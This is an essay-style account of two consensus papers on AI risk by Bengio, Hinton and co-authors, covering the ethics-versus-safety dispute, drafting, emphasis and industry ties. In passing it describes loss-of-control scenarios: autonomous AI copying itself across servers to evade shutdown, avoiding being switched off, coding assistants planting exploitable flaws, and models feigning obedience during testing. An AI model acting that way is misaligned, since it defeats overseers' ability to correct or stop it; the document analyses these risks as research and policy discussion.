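# Scientific consensus papers on AI that cover both social harms and loss of control

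## The two papers and the dispute they entered

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) is a short paper on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 22 other researchers. Just under seven months later, the same 24 people and one new co-author published a revised version in the journal *Science* as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). Both papers discuss harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation, and the possibility that humans lose control of autonomous AI systems. The researchers presented both as consensus papers, meaning that every listed author endorses the whole text.

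Covering both social harms and loss of control in one paper was a contested choice in 2023. Researchers had spent much of that year arguing in public over whether warnings about future AI help or hurt the people whom AI harms today.

### Dates, authors and places

The first version came out on 24 October 2023, according to an announcement by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Its argument ends on the fourth of seven pages, and references fill the rest. It appeared on the web before it was posted to the preprint server arXiv. In a later revision of the preprint, Bengio and colleagues kept the 24 names and most of the wording but added some material, including an item on "inclusive AI development", about reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect, and a passage that makes companies responsible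 for showing that their plans keep risks acceptably low. Quotations from "the 2023 paper" may therefore differ slightly depending on the version used.

The peer-reviewed *Science* version appeared on 20 May 2024 and is four pages long. Its twenty-fifth author is the computer vision researcher Trevor Darrell. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics, died before it was published, and his co-authors kept his name on the paper and added a note of remembrance.

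Both versions were released just before a summit of governments, because the authors wanted delegates to have their advice before they met. The first came out eight days before the AI Safety Summit held at Bletchley Park in England on 1–2 November 2023. The second came out one day before the follow-up summit held in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, and this time the authors made the connection explicit. In *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* paper, they complained that governments had done too little since Bletchley, and the co-author Philip Torr asked for a move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". Both versions draw on other people's research to advise governments and companies, and neither contains an experiment.

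### The letter, the sentence and the objection

Two public statements had already defined the dispute. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. According to Goudarzi (2023), a journalist at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed in March. The institute now lists 31,810 signatures.

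The letter covered both social harms and loss of control. Its signers asked whether people should let AI flood their information channels with propaganda and take over all the jobs, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. They wanted watermarks on synthetic content and legal liability for the harm AI causes. To support the claim that AI can pose profound risks, they cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of ever larger language models and one of the best-known works of AI ethics.

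The paper's four listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, responded critically to that citation before the end of the month, in a reply published through DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. In the reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. Axbom (2023), a writer who recommended the reply as soon as it appeared, reproduced its central paragraph, where the four wrote that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves" with a fantasy of AI utopia or apocalypse. The objection takes its usual name from that phrase. Mitchell, who had earlier overseen ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was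 "a privilege that some of us don't have".

The four authors argued that talk of powerful, mind-like machines exaggerates what the systems can do, and so leads people to trust a chatbot's output more than they should. They also argued that it shifts blame, because fewer people look at the company that built a machine if the danger seems to come from the machine itself. People usually reduce this argument to a complaint that science fiction takes up regulators' limited time. But if the authors are right about trust and blame, a warning about future AI can do damage even where regulators have time for every subject. They proposed transparency, accountability and rules against exploitative labour practices, which fit this diagnosis.

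On 15 May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton's warnings. They asked readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. They pointed out that experts had warned of AI's present risks for many years.

The second statement came two weeks later, on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety published it in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signers asked the world, in a single sentence, to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at the outset, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, who all put their names to the October paper, signed too. The sentence does not mention the harms people already feel, though the center,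 a non-profit in San Francisco, added in its press release that society must deal with them.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply, appeared the next day on the website of the research group fast.ai. Its argument rests on the difference between important and urgent problems. It noted that a pandemic and a war in Ukraine were under way and that catastrophic climate change had very likely begun, and questioned whether extinction from AI was equally pressing. It argued that if the signers thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to governments. This argument is strongest against the executives, who went on building AI, and weaker against a professor who thinks the danger is some years off and that preparation takes about as long.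 Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had made roughly that point in the press release, using COVID-19 as his example of a threat that the public noticed too late.

The October paper did not end the argument. Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender gave the objection its fullest form in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American's February 2024 issue, between the two versions of the paper. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They also argued that companies steer regulators away from the harms their products do by talking about imaginary catastrophes and citing their own weak research in support. As evidence, they pointed to the voluntary promises that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which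 they called toothless. The promises may well have been weak, but that does not show that talk of extinction made them weak, or that Washington would otherwise have acted on discrimination in housing.

Brauner and Chan (2023) argued the opposite in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time* in August, saying that society can and should address both. Two months later, Jan Brauner appeared as one of the October paper's two equal-contribution authors. The disagreement continued after both papers. A 2025 article from Brookings, the Washington think tank, welcomed that policymakers at that year's Paris summit had moved away from existential risk, at least for the time being, but insisted that they still need to understand it.

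### AI ethics and AI safety

Two research communities are behind the statements. AI ethics deals mainly with fairness, accountability and harms that are already happening. A typical study might test whether a lending or policing system treats one group worse than another. AI safety researchers mainly try to make capable AI systems reliable and prevent severe future harm. They might study whether a model could learn to pretend to obey during testing and behave differently afterwards.

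Two weeks before the October paper, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders described both camps in *AI Risks*, an essay on Schneier on Security that had first run in the *New York Times*. They called the safety people "doomsayers", including Hinton and Bengio, and the ethics people "reformers", including Safiya Umoja Noble, Rumman Chowdhury and Cathy O'Neil. These labels reflect the writers' sympathies, and they said they shared the reformers' concerns. The essay also helps explain why the quarrel was so bitter. They observed that many leading reformers are women, people of colour or LGBTQ people, with some connection to the communities that bear the harm, while very rich technologists have amplified the doomsayers. The two camps were fighting partly over who gets to define the problem. Schneier and Sanders also described a third faction, the "warriors", who see AI through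 national security and competition with China and fit into neither community.

The labels fit topics better than they fit people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studies who writes papers with whom across the two fields. To get a usable network, the study excluded everyone with only one paper in its collection, which left 4,564 people, or 22 per cent. Nearly four in five of the researchers in the data had therefore contributed a single paper, which is weak evidence that they belong to either field. Some people plainly work in both. The October paper cites a 2023 study of harms from "increasingly agentic" algorithms, which appeared at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a main venue for AI ethics. David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj are co-authors on both papers.

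Some people outside the safety camp also did not want to choose between present harms and future hazards. VentureBeat reported on a 2023 statement against AI harms whose signers included Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind. Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration that February, shared the statement along with her policy working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both warrant urgent attention.

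### What the terms mean

Bengio and colleagues sort the dangers into social harms, malicious use and loss of control.

Social harms are the damage AI does to people and institutions through ordinary use, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, an employer can discriminate without meaning to by screening applicants with software that gives lower scores to feminine-coded résumés.

Malicious use means deliberately using AI to do harm, as when a terrorist group uses a model to help make a pandemic pathogen. The authors want regulators to check whether a system can give such help before it goes on the market.

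Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop autonomous AI systems, which plan, act in the world and pursue goals. The authors described, for example, a system that copies itself across servers around the world, as computer worms do, so that switching off any one machine does little to stop it. They presented this as something future systems could do, whereas they called misinformation and discrimination already evident.

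Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as GPT-4 in 2023. A rule for "frontier" developers therefore covers different models from one year to the next, as newer systems overtake older ones.

The 2023 paper put the whole range of risks under the heading "societal-scale risks", a phrase the extinction statement's signers had applied to pandemics and nuclear war. The word "extreme" in the 2024 title points towards the worst outcomes, up to large-scale loss of life and human extinction, though the abstract still lists social harms first.

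These categories overlap. False stories count as a social harm when a chatbot makes them up and people believe them, but as malicious use when a government orders them. Other writers group the risks differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts them by cause: someone's intention, competitive pressure, accidents inside organisations, or the AI system itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence that Bengio chaired, puts loss of control under malfunctions, and effects on jobs, privacy and the environment under systemic risks.

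### The questions the papers raise

In a comment beneath the web text that Bengio and colleagues had posted, one of the co-authors explained why the October paper had seemed worth the work. The co-author called it the first detailed account of societal-scale risks from such credible experts, and their first joint statement, apart from the call for a pause, on what governments and companies should do. This somewhat overstates the paper's novelty. Hendrycks and his colleagues had published their overview in June, and the signers of the pause letter had also asked for regulators, audits and liability. The novelty lay more in who wrote the paper, because senior academics from China and the West had put their names to an argument as well as a list of measures.

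Twenty-five authors can sign a text that covers both discrimination and extinction because each of them takes both seriously, or because each tolerates the others' paragraphs, and readers cannot tell which from a list of names. The same co-author stressed that industry had taken no part, yet the disclosures in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* include Shai Shalev-Shwartz's post as chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. None of the four "Stochastic Parrots" authors co-wrote either paper.

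The argument makes two claims, and either could be wrong even if the other is right. The first is that people could lose control of AI. The second is that present and future harms share enough causes and remedies for society to work on both at once, which is the authors' answer to the charge of distraction. Because they timed both versions for summits, a practical test is whether governments and companies have since done any of what they asked.

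## How the authors settled which risks to include

Neither Jan Brauner nor Sören Mindermann, the paper's two equal-contribution authors, appears to have published an account of how the group wrote it. Their co-authors have spoken publicly mostly about AI and hardly at all about the drafting. Readers therefore do not know who first wanted to cover both discrimination and human extinction in one short text, who wrote which passage, what the group cut, whether the organisers asked a fairness researcher to join, or whether anyone read a draft and declined to sign.

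The public can still read the several versions of the text, the list of authors, their remarks to journalists and a few forum comments. These sources are decent evidence of which risks the authors gave the most space, but they reveal little about why.

### Traces of the drafting

Brauner and Mindermann probably organised the work and did much of the writing, judging by the equal-contribution note and their role in the publicity. They are listed last, after the more famous authors. When the *Science* version came out, the University of Oxford offered both to journalists for interviews, and Brauner posted the paper under the name JanB on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers.

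Notices from two other universities do not describe the drafting. The University of Toronto's *Sheila McIlraith co-authors consensus paper on AI risks and governance* gives the number of authors and their main demands. Tsinghua University's school of public policy, where the co-author Lan Xue chairs the academic committee, published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in English and Chinese, with an introduction that opens with three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

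The access dates in the reference list give a rough timetable for the drafting. Bengio and colleagues give 15 September 2023, more than five weeks before publication, as the access date for most of the web pages they cite. One of these pages is a Center for AI Safety document on policies that target both present and future harms, cited in the paragraph where they refuse to choose between the two. A page on ChatGPT plugins, cited for a sentence about how quickly developers gave GPT-4 the means to act, has a later access date of 16 October. The authors may therefore have planned by mid-September to connect present and future harms, and may still have been adjusting the passage on autonomous AI about a week before release. This is also an inference, and a fairly weak one, because reference software can stamp a whole batch of entries with one date.

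At least two abstracts circulated with the 2023 text. In the familiar one, the authors name large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control. In an undated copy with the same argument, Bengio and colleagues announce a consensus on "societal-scale risks" but name none. It is unclear which abstract is older. If the vaguer one is, the authors decided rather late to state the paper's wide range of risks in its opening lines.

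On LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, commenters on JanB's post *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* asked whether the 2024 version should have listed Daniel Kahneman as an author, since he had died and could not approve the last changes. Someone replied that he had approved the manuscript, including all the substantial content, after peer review but before the journal's editorial comments. A reply written as "we" added that, if the writer remembered correctly, the other authors had not gone through another round of approval for the final edits either.

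If both replies are accurate, the authors approved a reviewed manuscript, and the text then changed somewhat before it was printed. The printed article lacks a whole paragraph on misinformation and discrimination that the authors kept in their own manuscript. It is not public when that paragraph was removed or who removed it.

### How papers with many authors get written

In *Megapapers and How to Write Them*, Miles Brundage draws on the large AI policy papers he has helped to write to describe how such papers are usually produced. A small core group first agrees on the thesis and structure, sometimes after a workshop, and recruits more authors during the first drafting. Specific people then take charge of each section, while one or two editors repeatedly revise the whole text so that it doesn't read like separate essays. One or two people also take on the tiring job of getting the paper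 finished.

Brundage says some people join a paper because they want a publication, while others hope to move the text towards their own views or lend their credibility to a subject they think deserves attention. Some want to shape the paper from the beginning, and others wait until it has momentum. He also warns that if a core group has too much control, a paper can have an impressive list of authors but contain the work of only a few of them.

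Brundage's account shows how little readers can learn from a list of names about who made which decision. It isn't evidence about Bengio and his co-authors, who may have worked quite differently. In a group that worked as Brundage describes, the core members would have fixed the range of risks early. Someone who joined in the last month could have softened a sentence or asked for another reference, but would have found it hard to add a new subject. A historian's or psychologist's signature would then show that they accepted the range, but not that they had helped choose it.

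The comparison is also inexact. Brundage reserves his word "megapaper" for work with roughly 20 or more authors, 15 institutions and 10 disciplines. The 2023 paper has enough authors, but they list only about a dozen main employers and come from perhaps half a dozen disciplines. Brundage also thinks formal peer review is probably a waste of time for such papers and recommends serious informal review instead. The 2024 version went through formal review at *Science*, so reviewers and editors may also have influenced its scope, but their comments are not public.

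### Who the authors are

The *Science* version has 25 authors, of whom 19 are computer scientists, most of them specialists in machine learning. The other six are Yuval Noah Harari, a historian; Kahneman, a psychologist; Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar; Xue, who works on public policy and heads an institute for the international governance of AI; Qiqi Gao of the East China University of Political Science and Law; and Ashwin Acharya of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. This division is approximate because some of the computer scientists have also worked on policy. Bengio and Stuart Russell, for example, had written with Hadfield on how to regulate artificial agents.

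The notes to the University of Oxford's press release list many of the computer scientists by speciality. The list covers reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), security and privacy, computer vision, automated machine learning, and "several researchers in AI safety", but not fairness or AI ethics. None of the six authors from other disciplines is known mainly for studying algorithmic discrimination, and leading fairness researchers are not among the authors. The closest are David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, who worked together on a paper about the harms of increasingly agentic algorithms.

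The organisers did not necessarily keep fairness researchers out. In the autumn of 2023, after months of public argument, some might well have refused to sign a text that ended its list of dangers with extinction. The organisers may have asked them without success or never asked at all.

Bengio and colleagues drew on work from AI ethics. They cited a taxonomy of language-model risks from the 2022 Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency conference next to their list of social harms and malicious uses. To support their call for model registration and incident reporting, they cited "Model Cards for Model Reporting", a 2019 proposal for documenting what a model is for and how well it performs. Mitchell and Gebru, who also co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, helped write it. Bengio and colleagues supported the same call with a brief in which the AI Now Institute asked the European Union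 not to exempt general-purpose AI from its AI Act.

The references also connect particular authors with particular passages. Hadfield's proposal for a national registry of large models supports the demand for registration, and the 2024 manuscript adds two articles by Xue on agile governance, or regulation that can adapt quickly. A paper by Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel on whether a machine would let people switch it off supports the claim that AI systems could avoid human intervention. Brauner's magazine article with Chan supports the sentence on what present and emerging risks have in common. Krueger and Maharaj's paper supports the warning that competition could push companies and governments to hand decisions to AI, so research from a fairness conference is used in the argument about control. It is reasonable to guess that these authors shaped these passages, but the citations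 don't prove it, because people also cite colleagues who had no part in writing the sentence.

The 2023 text gives concrete examples for autonomous AI but none for discrimination, which is consistent with the make-up of the group. On autonomous AI, it reports that developers had adapted GPT-4 to browse the web, run chemistry experiments and use other AI models. It calls discrimination already evident and cites a Stanford report, but gives no case, affected group or number. A specialist in fairness would probably have asked for at least one example. The authors were also short of space, and may have thought that a harm everyone accepted needed no illustration.

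Geography may also have affected which risks were included. Seven of the 24 original authors had their main employer in Canada, six in the United States, four each in Britain and China, two in Israel and one in Germany. None listed an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The group included both Chinese and Western authors but left out much of the world, where people live with AI systems built elsewhere.

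### What the authors said about tone and emphasis

In the coverage that accompanied the release, Abbeel, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, was the only author who explained why he signed by contrasting the paper with earlier statements. He had not signed the previous open letters, and he told TIME that this paper's cautiously optimistic tone suited his view better than their alarm. He also said that people could be very optimistic about the future if they got a lot of things right.

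His remark is about tone. The dangers in the paper are no milder than those in the letters he had not signed, since it also warns that unchecked AI could end in human extinction. But it includes hopes for curing disease and raising living standards, and closes by saying that a responsible path exists. This was evidently enough for Abbeel. His case suggests that the organisers could widen their support by changing the tone while keeping the warning about extinction, though nobody has said that they chose the tone for that purpose.

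Bengio said the paper should help policymakers, the media and the public understand the risks and some of the remedies. Russell said governments now accepted the risks as real and were asking the AI community what to do. He also told TIME that the group wanted to present clear thinking on "AI safety", a narrower description of the subject than the abstract's.

The magazine's reporter, Will Henshall, noticed a particular focus on extreme risks seven months before the authors added "extreme" to the title. He also found that the recommendations were not new and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts from that May. The authors were endorsing an agenda that policy researchers worried about extreme risks had already developed. The emphasis on extreme risks may have come with that agenda, although this is again an inference.

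By May 2024 the differences among the authors were easier to see, because the University of Oxford had quoted eight of them. Philip Torr said one of the biggest immediate risks was that governments and industry would use AI to process data and control society, and he feared a totalitarian state with complete control. Harari, by contrast, warned that humanity was making something more powerful than itself, which might escape control and threaten the survival of the species.

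Hadfield said that AI laboratories spent far less on safety than on making systems more capable, and that they should put at least one third of their spending into safety and ethical use. Sheila McIlraith wanted international agreements restricting the development and use of AI, like those for nuclear power and biological weapons, before AI becomes part of critical infrastructure. Frank Hutter wanted more research, with public money for trustworthy AI and easy access for academics who work on less capable open-source systems.

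Jeff Clune's answer came closest to covering the paper's full range of risks. He listed hacking of essential networks, political manipulation at scale, killer drones, and AI systems that try to outsmart people and avoid being switched off, and he insisted that such risks might not be far away. Dawn Song called rapid AI progress both the biggest opportunity and the biggest risk for humanity. Russell demanded strict government regulation.

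None of the eight authors quoted in the press release mentioned bias or discrimination. Torr's fear of surveillance is the clearest mention of a social harm. Press officers chose the quotations to get attention on the eve of a summit about AI safety, so the selection cannot show what the authors cared about in private. The release is also blunter than the article. Its writers spoke of "a very real chance" that unchecked AI would lead to large-scale loss of life and human extinction, whereas the authors had written only that it could. Anyone who learned of the paper from the release would have thought it was about catastrophe.

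### What changed between 2023 and 2024

Three texts need comparing: the October 2023 paper, the authors' latest preprint (which cites work up to April 2024), and the article printed in *Science*.

The title changed from "AI risks" to "extreme AI risks". The printed article also dropped the heading "Societal-scale risks" and moved that section's contents into an opening section called "Rapid progress, high stakes". Russell and Andrew Critch had used the phrase "societal-scale risks" in a taxonomy they published in June 2023, which the authors cite in the 2024 manuscript. The printed article still uses the phrase in a remark about whether governments can build the expertise to evaluate such risks. There is no record of whether the authors or the editors wanted the new title.

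In 2023 the authors wrote that AI could amplify injustice, erode social stability, weaken society's shared understanding of reality, enable crime and terrorism, worsen global inequities, and make automated warfare, mass manipulation and surveillance easier. They added that some of these harms were especially likely in the hands of a few powerful actors. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* has a shorter list, which keeps injustice, stability, crime, warfare, manipulation and surveillance but drops terrorism, global inequities, the shared understanding of reality and the few powerful actors. The cuts removed the phrase that best expressed Torr's main worry, which he described to the press the week the paper was published.

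The authors also cut some material from the passage on loss of control, including a scenario in which AI coding assistants plant security flaws and later exploit them. They added an explanation of how flawed rewards or incomplete training data can leave a well-meaning developer with a system that has the wrong goals. They also made a prediction more cautious. In 2023 they wrote that advanced autonomous systems "will pose" unprecedented problems of control, and in 2024 that AI "may soon pose" them.

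The list of research problems also grew, from five items to nine. One of the new items is a call for inclusive AI development. In the manuscript, the authors support it with references to Virginia Eubanks on inequality and the economist Amartya Sen on social choice, the theory of how a group can reach one decision from its members' differing preferences. Sen's work is relevant because a system that serves many populations has to combine conflicting values, and no method of combining them is neutral, though the authors do not discuss this.

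An intermediate revision of the preprint already cites Sen, in a run of references dated 2023 or earlier. The item was therefore probably added soon after the first release and not at the request of the journal's reviewers. It may have been a response to criticism from AI ethics, or one of the authors may have noticed a gap.

The new item on risk assessment broadens the task beyond dangerous capabilities to include "risk in a societal context, with complex interactions and vulnerabilities". A capability test might show that a model can write persuasive propaganda. Researchers assessing the risk in context would also consider who will use it, through which channels, and whether the audience has other sources of news. People who study social harms have long worked this way, and the method also suits loss of control, because the damage an autonomous system could do depends on what people have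 connected it to.

These additions take up little space. In print, the item on inclusive development is one sentence of 19 words, while the item on evaluating dangerous capabilities has about 160. The remaining additions are on testing whether a model is truly aligned and on resilience, meaning here tools to detect and defend against influence operations, biological threats and cyberattacks. So the longer list covers every category of risk, with most of the detail on the severe ones.

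The most important difference is that the printed article omits the paragraph on misinformation and discrimination, which contained the claim about shared causes and remedies. The authors had left that paragraph almost untouched in the 2024 manuscript. Neither "misinformation" nor "discrimination" occurs in the printed passage on risks, though the authors still ask society there to anticipate the growth of ongoing harms as well as new risks.

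Lack of space is the most likely explanation for the omission. The authors had four pages in *Science*, including references, and put supporting material for several points in a supplement. A paragraph that responds to a dispute among researchers is also easy to cut from an article for policymakers. But the authors found room to explain how training goes wrong, so they or the editors did choose what to keep.

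### Counting the words

The table gives word counts as a rough measure of emphasis. It covers the "Societal-scale risks" section of the 2023 paper and of the 2024 manuscript. The printed article has no such section, so the table uses the corresponding passage, from the sentence that introduces large-scale risks to the one that ends with extinction. Hyphenated words count as one, and the counts exclude headings and reference numbers. In each text, the first paragraph is about social harms and malicious use, and the paragraphs after it are about autonomous AI and loss of control. A final paragraph, if there is one, is about the connection between present and future harms.

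| Version | Social harms and malicious use | Autonomous AI and loss of control | Connection between present and future harms | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 paper | 86 (14%) | 474 (76%) | 61 (10%) | 621 |
| 2024 manuscript | 65 (11%) | 487 (79%) | 61 (10%) | 613 |
| Printed in *Science* | 32 (9%) | 311 (91%) | 0 | 343 |

Counting by phrase separates social harms from malicious use more precisely than counting by paragraph. Inequality and surveillance count as social harms. Crime, terrorism, warfare and mass manipulation count as malicious use, as does the sentence in which malicious actors give an AI system harmful goals. The 2023 paper has 40 words on social harms (6 per cent), 23 on malicious use (4 per cent), 467 on loss of control (75 per cent), 61 on the connection and 30 that introduce the subject. The printed passage has 13 words on social harms, 18 on malicious use and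 304 on loss of control.

A different counting rule would change these figures somewhat. In 2023 the authors wrote that autonomy could amplify the other risks, and that cybercrime and manipulation could escalate once people lost control. If those two sentences counted as connecting the two categories, loss of control would fall to 69 per cent of the section. If the entire closing paragraph counted as social harms, their share would rise to 16 per cent. No reasonable rule would make the two shares close to equal. The references also favour loss of control. Of the 19 works that Bengio and colleagues cite for the first time in this section, 14 support the paragraphs on autonomous AI.

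These shares don't measure how much the authors cared about each risk. Most readers in 2023 already accepted that algorithms can discriminate, so a sentence was enough to cover it. Because few accepted that software might escape human control, the authors had to argue for it in several steps and defend each one, which would take more words even if they thought both risks equally serious. The count also leaves out the research and governance sections, where a measure such as incident reporting can address both discrimination and loss of control.

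The count shows that the passage on risks was mostly about loss of control from the start, so the 2024 title described the existing emphasis better than the 2023 title had. The text on the connection fell from 61 words to none, and the familiarity of the facts doesn't explain that cut. Someone who reads only the printed article sees the warning about loss of control without the reply to people who had called such warnings a distraction.

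## What kind of agreement the word consensus describes

The authors called their text a "short consensus paper" in 2023 and again in the 2024 manuscript, meaning that all of them stand behind it. Agreement among 25 authors can't establish the much larger claim that nearly everyone who studies the question accepts the answer, which is what "consensus" means in climate science and what many readers will take it to mean here.

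### Papers, letters, surveys and assessments

TIME described the document as an open letter on the day it came out, then added a correction: "It is a paper, not an open letter." In the corrected story, TIME still calls Russell a co-author of "the letter" and counts the paper as the third prominent statement that AI experts had signed that year.

Open letters and consensus papers are easy to confuse because both combine a list of famous names with a list of demands, but people agree to them in different ways. The organisers of an open letter write a short text and then collect signatures, so most signers accept wording they did not help write. That is how the pause letter could gather more than 30,000 names. A paper's co-authors are responsible for its argument, references and recommendations, and can at least ask for changes before publication. Co-authoring a paper is a stronger commitment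 than signing a letter, but far fewer people do it.

Survey researchers first choose a population, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, and then ask all of them the same questions, including people who don't take the subject seriously. The results can show how opinion divides but usually reveal little about people's reasons, because most respondents only tick boxes or type numbers for about fifteen minutes.

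A scientific assessment takes the most work. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, a position paper by Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani (2025), describes how the standard example, the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), works. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau picks the authors for their expertise while balancing regions, institutions and disciplines. The authors try to reach agreement through discussion and do not vote. They use fixed terms for degrees of likelihood, outsiders review the drafts several times, and dissenters can have their comments attached. In AI, the nearest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report.

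The 2023 and 2024 papers state views that their authors endorse. The 2024 paper also passed peer review at *Science*, but reviewers judge whether an argument is good enough to publish, not how many people believe it. The IPCC aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, whereas Bengio and his co-authors told companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

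Bommasani defines scientific consensus as general agreement among a field's experts, based on rigorous evidence built up over time. He lists the 2024 paper among several that made "inroads towards consensus on specific topics among smaller coalitions of experts", which seems about right.

The manuscript abstract of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* reports a "lack of consensus" among researchers on how exactly extreme risks arise and how to manage them, yet it also calls the text a consensus paper. Both descriptions can be true, because the paper's 25 authors can agree with one another and also agree that their colleagues are divided. The abstract printed in *Science* omits the phrase "consensus paper" and limits the reported disagreement to how to manage the risks, so anyone who reads only that version might suppose that researchers already agree on how the risks arise.

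### From 25 names to a field

A reader who sees the word "consensus" above the names of Hinton and Bengio may well make three inferences, each weaker than the one before: that these people agree, that they are leading experts, and that leading experts therefore agree.

It is mostly true that the authors agree, though the last edits to the *Science* text complicate this. People who sign the same paper can still privately disagree about how likely each danger is. The authors wrote that AI "could" end in human extinction, and someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred can accept that sentence as readily as someone who thinks it is one in two.

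The 25 authors are leading experts in machine learning. But much of the paper is about the future of a technology and how governments should respond to it, and skill at building AI does not automatically extend to either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, notes that the researchers it surveyed are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts know little about the core concepts of AI safety. That finding favours the 25 authors over the average machine-learning researcher, since several of them have worked on safety for years. It also means that "expert" can refer to quite different people, depending on who uses the word.

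The conclusion doesn't follow even if the first two steps are sound, because people became authors by invitation, and nobody who rejected the argument would have stayed on the list. The organisers of one large survey were able to contact roughly 20,000 AI researchers. If only one in a hundred of them accepted the argument, there would still be 200 possible co-authors, eight times as many as the paper needed. An author list of this length is therefore compatible with almost any level of support in the field.

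A small survey at Harvard shows how much results can depend on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event on extinction risk from AI answered a question adapted from one used by Grace and colleagues. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. Some of the gap may come from slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress, but people who attend an event on extinction are unusually likely to be worried about it.

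Famous names are some evidence that specialists take a view seriously, since it would be hard to recruit three Turing Award winners for one that specialists considered absurd. But Hinton and Bengio shared their award with Yann LeCun, who, according to *Why do Experts Disagree*, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero. Someone who invited different people could have assembled an eminent list for the opposite conclusion.

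The author list does refute the claim that no serious AI researcher believes in these dangers. The rest of the field has yet to agree, but that doesn't count against the authors. According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon emissions would warm the planet, some eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus on it. Scientists accept new claims slowly because their rules of evidence are strict, so individuals can be right long before their colleagues are convinced. They can also be wrong, and readers can't tell which from an author list.

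### Kahneman and the final text

Daniel Kahneman died on 27 March 2024, nearly eight weeks before *Science* published the second version. He had approved the reviewed manuscript but not the final edits, according to the forum exchange described earlier. He was alive when the October 2023 paper came out, and there is no reason to doubt that he endorsed it.

In the manuscript, the authors cite the extinction statement to support the abstract's sentence on the lack of consensus, and they give 1 May 2024 as the date they accessed it. Someone was therefore still working on that reference, and possibly on the sentence, about five weeks after Kahneman's death, though they may only have been tidying up.

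Authorship can mean that a person did part of the work or that they vouch for the result. The note of remembrance credits Kahneman with "remarkable contributions to this paper", and if he did contribute, it would have been wrong to remove him. Whether he vouched for the result is harder to settle. A strict standard would require every author to approve every printed word, which Kahneman did not do. The others may not have approved the last edits either, in which case most of the list would fail that standard. A more reasonable standard would require that each author approved the claims and that later changes left those claims intact.

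Line edits would pass that test. Removing the paragraph on misinformation and discrimination is a less clear case, because it cut the authors' argument that society need not choose between present and future harms. If the paragraph was cut after Kahneman gave his approval, he endorsed a broader argument than the one printed under his name. Unlike the other authors, he could not read the published article and object to it.

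### Ties to industry

In a comment beneath the paper that Bengio and colleagues posted in October 2023, Jan Brauner praised it for uniting top academics from China and the West "with no participation from industry". Russell was more cautious, telling TIME that the authors wanted to present clear thinking "reasonably free of influence from vested interests".

The disclosures in the 2024 manuscript show why his wording was safer. The table lists the ties to companies, with starting dates where the disclosures or TIME's October 2023 story give them.

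| Author | Tie to industry | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| Pieter Abbeel | Co-founder of Covariant, a robotics company | Before October 2023 |
| Pieter Abbeel | Investment partner at AIX Ventures | No date given |
| Jeff Clune | Senior research adviser to Google DeepMind | No date given |
| Trevor Darrell | Co-founder of Prompt AI | No date given; he became an author only in 2024 |
| Anca Dragan | Post at Google DeepMind | After the authors had written the manuscript |
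| Gillian Hadfield | Senior policy adviser to OpenAI | 2018, ending in 2023 |
| Shai Shalev-Shwartz | Chief technology officer of Mobileye | No date given |
| Dawn Song | President of Oasis Labs | No date given |

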